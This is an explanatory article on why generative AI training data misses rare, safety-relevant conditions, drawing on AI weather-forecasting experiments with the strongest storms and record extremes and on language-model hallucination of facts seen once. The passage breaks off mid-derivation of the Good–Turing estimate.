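# How training data for generative AI misses rare conditions that matter for safety

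## How a dataset can miss the conditions that cause accidents

A generative model is a machine-learning model that learns the distribution of its training data and produces new text, images, forecasts or designs from it. People use such models to write, forecast the weather, propose drug molecules and create driving scenes for testing cars. Each model estimates what is likely from a sample, a finite set of records that someone gathered from a much larger world.

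Many serious accidents begin in situations that appear rarely or never in a sample. An outlier condition is a situation that is rare or extreme relative to the data but possible in use, such as a record storm or an unusual combination of faults. These conditions lie in the tail, the low-probability part of a distribution. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, also places the failures of drones, robots and autonomous vessels in the tail. It attributes them to combinations of starting conditions, sensor noise and surroundings that seldom arise in normal operation but do great damage when they do.

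A rare condition, such as a hurricane near the top of the scale striking Puerto Rico, can shape a model and show up in its test results only if five things happen. The condition must occur during the years the data span, instruments must record it, the dataset's builders must select the record, the record must influence training, and the test set must contain a case of it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) divides machine learning in a similar way and identifies separate biases in sampling, measurement, model building, evaluation and use.

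### Occurrence, and the limits of a fair sample

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 with winds near 155 miles per hour (135 knots). It was the strongest hurricane to make landfall there since 1928, according to the US National Hurricane Center's report *Hurricane Maria* (Pasch, Penny and Berg, 2018). Even a complete archive of the island's weather from 1929 to 2016 therefore contains no landfall as strong. This gap is a sampling limit, which arises when a fair sample, one in which every case has the same chance of inclusion, is too small to contain rare cases.

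The size of the problem follows from a short formula. If a condition has probability *p* on each independent draw, a sample of *n* draws misses it entirely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a condition with probability 1 in 100,000:

| Sample size | Expected number of cases | Chance that the sample has none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
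| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

If a rare condition occurs on average once in every N examples, a dataset of N independent examples still has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it. Real datasets usually miss rare conditions more often than the table shows, because their examples are not independent. For instance, a thousand video frames from one drive all show the same weather.

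A dataset can be "representative" in at least two senses, and only one requires it to include rare conditions. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) contrasts a miniature, which reproduces the proportions of the population, with a sample that includes at least one case from every relevant part of it. A perfect miniature of 100,000 cases contains a one-in-100,000 condition at most once. The second kind of sample aims at coverage, the share of relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a dataset contains. Engineers have proposed several ways to measure coverage. Achieving it usually requires collecting rare cases far out of proportion to their frequency.

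### Recording and selection, where more data may not help

Extreme conditions can break the instruments that record them, as Hurricane Maria did in Puerto Rico. Just before the storm's centre came ashore, the wind destroyed the island's Doppler weather radar. Tide gauges at Yabucoa, San Juan and Vieques went offline for a time and may have missed the highest water. Aircraft and satellites kept observing the storm, but its official wind speed at landfall is extrapolated from the weakening that aircraft had measured earlier. Weather Underground describes such losses as typical when a category 5 hurricane makes landfall. During Hurricane Irma, an official station on Barbuda reported a gust of 155 miles per hour before its instrument failed.

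Measurements become less likely as the wind gets stronger. This is sampling bias, a gap that arises because some cases are less likely than others to enter the data, regardless of the sample's size.

Bias can also enter when accurate measurements are filtered. In 1984 NASA's method for turning satellite readings into ozone totals relied on 21 standard profiles, which ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of the thickness of the ozone layer. The software flagged readings far outside that range as unreliable, and so rejected a large amount of data from September and October 1983 that showed the ozone hole over Antarctica. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that the satellite team found the anomaly within hours of processing the data, although a popular account says NASA noticed it only after British scientists published their own measurements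 in May 1985. The team then lost months because the ground station at the South Pole had mistakenly reported values about twice as high. The loss of data was temporary because people looked at the flags, which they can't do if a filter silently deletes what it rejects. With written text, selection starts earlier, because writers choose what to record, emphasise or omit, and a model inherits the resulting skew, known as author bias.

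Collecting more data of the same kind fixes a sampling limit but not a sampling bias. Suppose instruments capture a one-in-100,000 condition at a tenth of the rate for ordinary weather. It then appears in the data as a one-in-a-million event, and a sample of 100,000 misses it 90% of the time instead of 37%. A larger archive will eventually include some cases but will still underrepresent the condition. If the condition always destroys the instrument, no archive of that instrument's readings will include any cases.

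Surveys give the clearest measurements of how little size helps. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. One recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people tracked the official figure well. For April, the accuracy of the giant survey matched that of a random sample of fewer than ten. The error of a survey average splits exactly into three factors:

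error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the population size, *n* is the sample size, *σ* is the spread of answers in the population, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. Random sampling keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero. Without random sampling, even a tiny correlation is enough to make an estimate from a large sample badly wrong, because the middle factor stays large until the sample approaches the whole population.

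Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found that a slight response bias greatly reduced the information in a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 election. The correlation between responding and voting for Donald Trump averaged about −0.0044 across the states. That was enough to make the 4,222 respondents in Texas equivalent to 19 randomly chosen people, and the 88 in Wyoming equivalent to 17. These surveys estimate averages, not rare extremes, but a model's training data has the same weakness in a worse form, because any collection of weather or driving data covers only a tiny share of the weather and driving that could happen.

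Data gathered another way does help. After Hurricane Maria, surveyors measured high-water marks inside buildings at Punta Santiago, which gave estimates of the flood where the nearby gauge may have missed the peak.

### The weight of a rare case in training

Suppose the storm survives into the dataset. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's errors, averaged over the training examples. If a fraction *π* of the examples are rare cases, the average is

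loss = (1 − *π*) × (loss on common cases) + *π* × (loss on rare cases)

If rare cases make up a fraction *π* = 0.001 of the training data, reducing the loss on them by a full unit lowers the average loss by 0.001. Reducing the loss on common cases by 0.001 has almost the same effect. Training therefore favors the common cases when a model can improve on one group only by doing worse on the other.

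Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) make this argument about medicine in *The Average Patient Fallacy*. They say that rare cases, which make up a share *π* of the data, contribute at most *π*/(1 − *π*) as much as common ones to the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters. They support the argument with clinical examples, not an experiment, and the bound holds only if a rare case produces no larger a gradient than a common one. Rare cases often do produce larger gradients, because a model tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar cases. A model with enough capacity may also fit both groups without doing worse on either.

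*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, says that the expected update to a language model from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears in the training text, and that later updates from common material often overwrite those from rare material. It also cites evidence that larger models lose less rare knowledge. Even after training, a model may never produce a rare but correct answer it has learned, because many systems generate text by discarding the least probable next words and choosing among the rest.

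### Test sets, averages and clean runs

The last step is testing, and a test set with few or no examples of a condition hides the effects of all the earlier losses. If a condition makes up 0.1% of the test set, a model that fails every case of it loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A model that scores 99.5% could therefore have handled every case of the condition correctly or failed them all.

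An average score can hide failures even on a sizeable group. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model is a classifier, but averages can hide failures in generative models in the same way. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 1 means it ranks every sick patient above every healthy one and 0.5 means chance. It scored 0.77 on patients with untreated collapsed lungs, whose lives were at risk, and 0.94 on those who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected cases that doctors had already found. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which a medical model fails do not always match the categories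 its developers have recorded, so they may not have the breakdown that would expose the failure.

Breaking results down by condition again leaves too few rare cases to measure error rates precisely. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, tested chest X-ray models on 1,500 images that included only 56 positive cases of rare findings, with 3 to 19 cases per finding. Their baseline model missed about two-thirds of the rare positives, with an uncertainty interval of 51% to 82%. For the finding with three cases, one more miss raises the miss rate by 33 percentage points.

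People can easily conclude too much from a test with no failures. If a system passes all *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at the 95% level is the rate at which it would pass them all only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300 at that level. A system that fails whenever a one-in-100,000 condition occurs will pass such a test about 90% of the time.

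Medicine has used the rule for decades, though *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting zero events does not show that a treatment is harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, where the upper bound is higher because there are fewer people. If 3,000 patients take a drug without a given side effect, the bound is 1 in 1,000, but if only 60 of them are over eighty, the bound for that age group is 1 in 20. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so 10,000 calm days without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in a hurricane.

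Safety engineers ask for failure rates far too low for this kind of testing to confirm. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, cites rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take three billion trials without a failure. DNV recommends testing more heavily where failures seem likely, then weighting each result by how often its conditions arise in normal operation.

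### Severity and stated limits

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but safety engineers try to limit risk, which the National Academies define as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Suppose a delivery vehicle has two faults. One causes a $100 scrape on 1 trip in 100, an average cost of $1 a trip. The other causes a $10 million crash on 1 trip in 100,000, an average of $100 a trip. Counting errors gives the scrape a thousand times the weight of the crash, even though the crash has a hundred times the expected cost.

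Engineers therefore begin with hazards rather than data. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a stopped truck that its sensors have not detected. In hazard analysis, engineers search systematically for hazards and their causes before anyone uses the system. Training can then take severity into account. Azhir and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by a weight for its medical importance, including the risk of death. They concede that choosing the weights is a value judgement, and that too much weight on rare cases can harm performance on common ones. Weighting also cannot help with a condition that has no examples, because there is no loss to multiply.

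A second tool is to limit the system to an operational design domain, the stated conditions engineers designed it for. If a self-driving car operates only in daylight on dry freeways, for example, a lack of snow in its training data matters less than a lack of low sun. This is hard to do with general-purpose generative models. The National Academies observe that models trained on internet-scale text and images have only an implicit domain, consisting of whatever their data happened to cover, and that its limits are hard to identify.

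### Absence from the data is not proof of failure

According to the same report, engineers cannot trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. This does not mean the model will fail on them. Models generalise by applying patterns from the cases in their data to new cases, and sometimes the result is right. Rarity alone is also a poor predictor of failure. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that images with metal implants scored 0.98, against 0.91 overall, though they made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, presumably because metal is easy to see. The ozone team extended the standard profiles in a straight line to go below its own 200-unit floor, and later comparisons showed that the errors in its first maps were not large. Neither example involves a learned model applied to a condition wholly absent from its data, so they show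 that extrapolation can work but not how often it does.

Some failures on rare cases also have causes other than the data. When Pham and colleagues lowered one model's cut-off for reporting a rare finding, without changing its scores, the share of missed cases fell from 47% to 27%. The change also produced many more alerts, about 39 rare-finding labels per 100 patients' images instead of 5. The model had learned more about those diseases than its original decisions showed. To attribute a failure to a data gap, researchers need a comparison in which little else changes. Ideally, they would train the same model with and without the cases in question, as one group has done with the strongest storms in a weather model's training data.

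## Weather models trained without the strongest storms

AI weather models forecast without solving the equations of atmospheric motion, which forecasters have solved on large computers for half a century. Each model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state six or twelve hours later, and repeats the step on its own output to forecast further ahead. Most learn the step from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by fitting a physics-based model to old observations. The training data usually start in 1979, and about forty years is a short record for storms that reach a given coast once in a century.

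### Removing the storms on purpose

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data with and without the strongest storms. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the record contains no case of it. The group wanted to know whether a model could learn to forecast one from weaker events of the same kind. They chose FourCastNet because its code was public and it costs far less to train than newer models.

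The researchers used air pressure to decide what to delete, because pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). In ERA5, a reading below 988 hPa in the tropics roughly marks a major hurricane or typhoon, Category 3 or above on the five-step scale of wind strength. The researchers built five training sets from 1979 to 2015 data and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights.

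| Training set | What the group removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the global snapshots, none with a strong tropical storm | About the same as full |
| No strong storms | Every snapshot with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Strengthening stalls near 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Only snapshots with such a storm there | Storms there strengthen, many to Category 5 |
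| None in the North Atlantic | Only snapshots with such a storm there | Storms there strengthen, many to Category 5 |

The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5, which the group defined as pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states. That gives 5,100 forecasts for each training set tested on all 20 storms.

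Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023, is a typical case. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data, or on data with random samples removed, reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. When strong storms were left out of training, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, and nothing in them would have revealed the error.

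Across the 20 storms, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day. As the real storm approached 988 hPa, the limit of their tropical training data, the forecast storm strengthened much more slowly. If a forecast began with a storm already past that limit, the networks weakened it. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

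The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global and tropical accuracy, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The random-removal networks also had a quarter less data, but they forecast the storms about as well as the full ones, so the size of the dataset does not explain the failure. A lack of low pressure does not explain it either, because the reduced dataset kept plenty of mid-latitude storms with pressure below 988 hPa, and they didn't help. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive a mid-latitude one, so wind and pressure vary together differently in the two. The reduced dataset lacked the combination of wind and pressure found in the strongest tropical cyclones. Checking each variable separately over the whole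 globe would not have revealed this gap.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the forecast storms kept the balance found in real cyclones, where the pull of low pressure roughly equals the Coriolis and centrifugal forces on the circling air. The forecast storms violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. Enforcing the balance might therefore do little to improve forecasts of storms absent from the data.

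Removing strong storms in one ocean from the training data hurt forecasts much less than removing them worldwide. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted strengthening in all 13 Western Pacific tests, and for three of those storms they performed about as well as networks trained on the full data. They may have done worse on the others because they had fewer strong storms to learn from, since about half of the storms removed in the worldwide experiment were in the Western Pacific.

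The networks differed in little except the storms in their training data, so the experiment is strong evidence that leaving out the strongest storms caused the failure. It covers one early model and one kind of weather. The researchers expect other AI weather models to share the limitation because they learn in much the same way, but acknowledge that a model might learn some other kinds of extreme weather from weaker examples.

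### Records that fell on their own

A deliberate gap gives a clear cause, but forecasters have to deal with the gaps that history leaves. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the weather went beyond anything in the training years at the same place. For a variable *x*, such as temperature, they defined the record at place *s* in calendar month *m* as

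*r*(*s*, *m*) = the highest value of *x* at *s* in month *m* of any year from 1979 to 2017

A later observation breaks the heat or wind record if it exceeds *r*(*s*, *m*). For cold, the record is the lowest value, and a later observation breaks it by falling below it. A "place" is a cell of the ERA5 grid, about 28 kilometres across at the equator. By this definition, the land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. These are far from independent tests, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

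The group tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three models beat it on wind at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in forecasts only a few days ahead. The same happened in 2018.

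The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. The further a heatwave went past the old maximum, the more the models underestimated it, as if a soft cap held their forecasts near a local limit. They also forecast too few records. HRES's errors for cold records stayed nearly constant regardless of the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records only mildly.

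Scoring forecasts only on days when something extreme happened can reward overprediction, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicts record heat every day would score well because false alarms on ordinary days aren't counted. HRES slightly overpredicted the number of heat records at short lead times, so this kind of selection could have inflated its score. To check, Zhang and colleagues instead selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for daily operations predicted a record. HRES still did better, though on a much smaller set of events. They also counted false alarms. For any given share of real records caught, HRES's record warnings were correct more often than GraphCast's.

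Another problem is that the main comparison judges the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. When the group judged HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against that ECMWF estimate alone, HRES again performed best.

The benchmark is broader than the storm experiment but is weaker evidence about cause, because nobody retrained the AI models with the missing records added. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' failure to extrapolate beyond their training data. The soft cap fits that explanation, but it could also come at least partly from the way developers trained these models.

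All three AI models are deterministic, meaning that they give one forecast rather than a range, and developers usually train such models to minimise the average squared error. If a storm is equally likely to deepen to 950 hPa or stay at 990 hPa, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 970 hPa, which matches neither outcome. This kind of training makes forecasts of extremes too weak even when the data contain plenty of them. The effect usually increases with lead time, but the advantage of HRES on records was greatest at short lead times, so the effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

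### Better tracks and weak winds

Probabilistic models avoid the compromise forecast by producing many forecasts, each a possible course of the weather. In this respect, they resemble text and image generators more closely than GraphCast does. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three such models, GenCast and FGN from Google DeepMind and FourCastNet 3 from Nvidia, on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. They compared the models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of about 50 simulations run from slightly different starting points.

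For each storm, the group converted the forecast positions into a probability map and scored the probability at the storm's actual position. On storms from 2025, FGN beat the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases and GenCast beat it in 78%. The AI models' lead was smaller on storms from 2021 to 2023, where GenCast beat the ensemble in 68% of cases and FourCastNet 3 beat it in 58%. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately than the physics-based ensemble.

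The 90% figure covers only 41 of the 53 storms from 2025. The group kept a storm only if every model had at least ten forecasts with a recognisable version of it at five or more lead times, which excludes storms that a model mostly failed to produce. Across all 53, FGN produced a matching storm in 79% of forecasts, compared with 66% for the physics-based ensemble. The test includes only cyclones that formed, so it cannot show how often the models forecast a cyclone that never forms. For storm tracks, TCBench, a separate 2026 benchmark, ranked an American physics-based ensemble above the AI ensembles it tested, but it used different models, seasons and scores.

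FGN and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The two models' storms also had pressures that were too high, but their structure was realistic, with wind rising as pressure fell. In FGN's forecasts, wind and pressure had a rank correlation of −0.83, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's estimates of the actual weather.

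The training data may be one reason the storms are too weak. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still produce weak storms. Google DeepMind trained both models further on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger winds, but their storms stayed close to ERA5 in strength. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original data still influence the models, though they do not present this as a proven cause. If they are right, the winds are weak because ERA5 does not record extremes at full strength, and adding more years of ERA5 would not correct the problem.

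These results do not contradict the storm-removal experiment. Nobody had removed the strong cyclones from the training data of FGN or GenCast, so the test did not measure how well they forecast a kind of storm missing from that data. Accurate track forecasts are also weak evidence about how a model handles missing extremes, because large-scale winds steer cyclones, and such winds are common in any archive. Even the FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms forecast the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as those trained on the full data.

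### Unprecedented in Dubai but not elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, gives 24-hour totals of 144 millimetres at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain, and 259.5 millimetres at the country's wettest station, reportedly a national record. In the ERA5 dataset, which averages rain over wider areas, a box 100 kilometres across around the city received 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres during the AI models' training years.

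Two AI models forecast this storm anyway. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the storm experiment, found that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicted peak rainfall above 50 millimetres five days ahead. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted more than 40 millimetres. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so the case shows that AI models can forecast a local gray swan, but not that they do it better than physics-based models.

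The study separates two ways in which a model could succeed:

- **Extrapolation:** the model learns from weaker storms around Dubai and extends the pattern to a strength absent from the data.
- **Translocation:** the model learns from equally strong or stronger storms of the same type in other parts of the world and applies the pattern to Dubai.

A mid-latitude cyclone drawing moist air northward caused the flood. That flow of moisture was far outside the range of the training data for Dubai. But the data contained many cyclones of the same type, with as much rain or more, between 20 and 50 degrees north.

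Retraining GraphCast from scratch without those storms would have cost too much, so the researchers instead capped rainfall at 30 millimetres per 12 hours in every similar storm outside the Dubai area. They left the Dubai data unchanged and trained GraphCast further on the modified dataset. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres. It still predicted the large-scale winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 test dates in 2024 barely changed.

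The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai depends on data from elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. The cap keeps strong storms in the training data with false rainfall totals, which teaches the model that such weather brings no more than 30 millimetres. The FourCastNet experiment is the better test of extrapolation because it left the strong storms out, so it did not teach the model a false limit.

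Including a stronger storm in the training data did not guarantee a good forecast. The same study tested GraphCast on the five wettest storms of Dubai's type from 2020 to 2023, each with roughly 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included one storm of this type with 126 millimetres, but its five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked between 30 and 60 millimetres. In Florida in December 2023, for example, about 90 millimetres fell and GraphCast predicted close to 60.

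### Why the results differ

In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 papers and found that much of the apparent conflict between the papers' findings comes from what each study measured. AI models tend to be better at forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones and the location of weather systems, while physics-based models tend to be better at forecasting how intense the worst weather becomes. For example, three to four days before a cold front crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, AI models forecast its timing better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models missed its extreme sharpness. The researchers who studied the front speculate that the AI models had learned the typical speed of fronts, which happened to suit this one. If so, relying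 on typical patterns would make them worse at forecasting whatever was unusual about it.

Whether a model is deterministic also matters, and FuXi's forecasts for Dubai help to separate the effect of smoothing from that of rare storms missing from the training data. FuXi predicted only about 25 millimetres of rain five days ahead, less than the old local maximum, but 44 millimetres one day ahead. Both forecasts relied on the same training data, so a lack of similar storms cannot be the main reason for the low five-day figure. Sun and colleagues attribute most of it to smoothing. Neural networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, and a forecast that puts heavy rain slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, for the rain it predicted and for the rain it missed. Training that rewards accuracy many days ahead makes the smoothing worse.

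Probabilistic models should suffer less from smoothing, but their training data still lacks the strongest storms. Zhang and colleagues expect them to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same ERA5 data. There is little evidence either way. Messori and colleagues report that nearly all tests on record-breaking weather used deterministic models, and that there are few independent tests of probabilistic ones. For a June 2023 heatwave in northern China, a generative ensemble gave better probabilities than ECMWF's, but both underestimated the heat in the northeast of the region. Repeating the storm-removal experiment with a probabilistic model like GenCast would show how far the FourCastNet result depends on deterministic training.

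It also matters whether an event is new to one place or to the whole dataset. FourCastNet failed in the storm-removal experiment, where the storms were new to the whole dataset, while GraphCast succeeded on the Dubai event, which was new only locally. The record benchmark mixes the two kinds of event because it defines each record for a single cell and month, so a temperature that breaks a January record in Siberia can count even though it is ordinary in Spain.

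Most of the heat records had matching values somewhere in the training data, but the AI models still handled them poorly. A useful precedent may have to resemble the new event in how the weather works, as well as in how hot or windy it gets. FourCastNet's failure to benefit from mid-latitude storms suggests this explanation, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has sorted the 2020 records by whether such a precedent existed.

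The most dangerous case for someone issuing warnings is an event with no close precedent anywhere, because the forecast can look normal but be far too mild. Zhang and colleagues recommend funding and running physics-based and AI models side by side. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) adds that AI models still rely on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for the starting state of each forecast, so a decline in physics-based modelling would harm AI forecasting too.

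### Simulating the missing extremes

Sun and colleagues propose adding synthetic data for storms that have no recorded cases to weight. Synthetic data is produced by a model or simulator rather than recorded by instruments, and developers of self-driving cars generate driving scenes for the same purpose. An AI model used to generate storms may miss the same ones if it was trained on the same short record, and researchers have yet to show that generative models can produce realistic extremes beyond those in their training data. A physics-based model can produce a stronger storm than any on record because its equations don't depend on what has already happened. But this can take a lot of computing, because researchers who simply run the model would have to simulate many thousands of years to collect a few once-in-a-thousand-years events.

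Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced the cost by using an AI model to steer a physics-based one. They tested the method on week-long summer heatwaves over France and the US Midwest, in four steps:

1. Train an AI model on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model.
2. Start 400 PlaSim simulations in early July.
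3. At set times, use the AI model to forecast how hot each simulation will be at the start of August. Copy the promising ones and stop the unpromising ones.
4. Correct for the copying and stopping when estimating how often such heat occurs.

PlaSim needs little enough computation that the researchers could run it 50,000 times without steering and check the steered method against the results. The steered method matched them for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. Without steering, the same number of simulations as the steered method used gave reliable estimates only for heatwaves up to about as rare as once in 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-years heatwave, steering reduced the computation needed more than a hundredfold on most of the researchers' measures. When they ran the AI model alone 50,000 times, it got the frequency of heatwaves wrong even for events that come about once a decade.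 Its forecasts were still good enough to rank the simulations, and PlaSim, the physics-based model, generated the weather.

The method found PlaSim's rare heatwaves in the test, but Lancelin and colleagues acknowledge that the real atmosphere may produce them at a different rate.

Zhang and colleagues call training on such simulated events a promising way to improve AI forecasts, but the FourCastNet experiment they cite restored real storms from ERA5 to the training data, not simulated ones. The most direct support comes from Hassanzadeh's conference talk, *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*. Hassanzadeh reports in the abstract that a few very rare events from a physics-based model can be enough to retrain an AI model to forecast gray swans accurately, but gives no error figures there.

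Other researchers are trying to generate extreme weather directly with AI models. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes HiRO-ACEv2, which imitates a detailed physics-based model of the global atmosphere using less than a three-hundredth of the computing resources. One network simulates the weather on a 100-kilometre grid, and a second adds detail down to 3 kilometres. The system can produce large numbers of cyclones, and its developers took particular care to match how often the original model produces extreme values. But Sun and colleagues warn that such imitations may be unreliable for storms stronger than those in their training data, however many storms they generate.

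A more targeted method starts from a real storm and searches for a small change that would have made it worse. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. The model is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how each detail of the starting weather affects the final forecast. Their example was Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. Their target was very low pressure near where Hurricane Sandy struck the US coast in 2012. They adjusted the starting weather step by step towards that target, with a penalty on large changes.

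After 1,000 steps, the simulated Fiona turned west towards the mid-Atlantic coast, as Sandy had, and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with Sandy's 940. Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around the hurricane rather than to the hurricane itself. None of 1,000 trials with random changes of similar size produced a similar result. The method produced similar outcomes for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Another group applied it to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave and found starting conditions that made the heatwave 3.7°C hotter than the most extreme of 75 ordinary simulations.

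The search used a grid spacing of 2.8 degrees, roughly 300 kilometres, which is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered starting weather on a grid four times finer, the storm was somewhat weaker, but its central pressure of 929 hPa was still lower than Sandy's. The method also doesn't estimate how likely the storm is. One feature of the altered weather, a pool of cold air high over the eastern United States, was near the limit of what weather balloons there have recorded for the time of year, which suggests that the storm is very unlikely. A planner can still use it to test a flood defence. Developers who wanted to train a model on it would have to decide how often to include it in the training data without knowing how often such a storm would occur.

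## Facts that appear only once in the training text

An AI model can sometimes forecast a storm unlike any in the local record because weather obeys physical laws, but many facts in text follow no rule that a model could learn. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a language model can give the date only if it has read it or guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

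Researchers call plausible false statements hallucinations. A wrong birthday does little harm, but a wrong answer about a rare drug reaction can injure a patient. The same statistics apply to both errors, and they depend on monofacts, which are facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a hospital collects ten reports of drug reactions. Four describe reaction A, three describe B, and C, D and E have one report each. The missing mass is the probability that the next report describes a reaction none of the ten mentions. Past frequencies are no help, because every unseen reaction has a frequency of zero. The Good–Turing estimate uses the monofacts instead:

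estimated missing mass = monofact rate = (items seen exactly once) / (sample size) = 3/10

To see why, we can set aside one of the ten reports at random and check whether the other nine mention its reaction. They will if the reaction is A or B, but not if it is C, D or E. Three of the ten reports therefore describe a reaction that appears in none of the others, which suggests that about three in ten future reports will also describe a new one.

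The algebra is short. A reaction with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* independent reports with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, because it can fall in any of *n* positions and must miss the others. Adding this up over all reactions and dividing by *n* gives

(expected number of monofacts) / *n* = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

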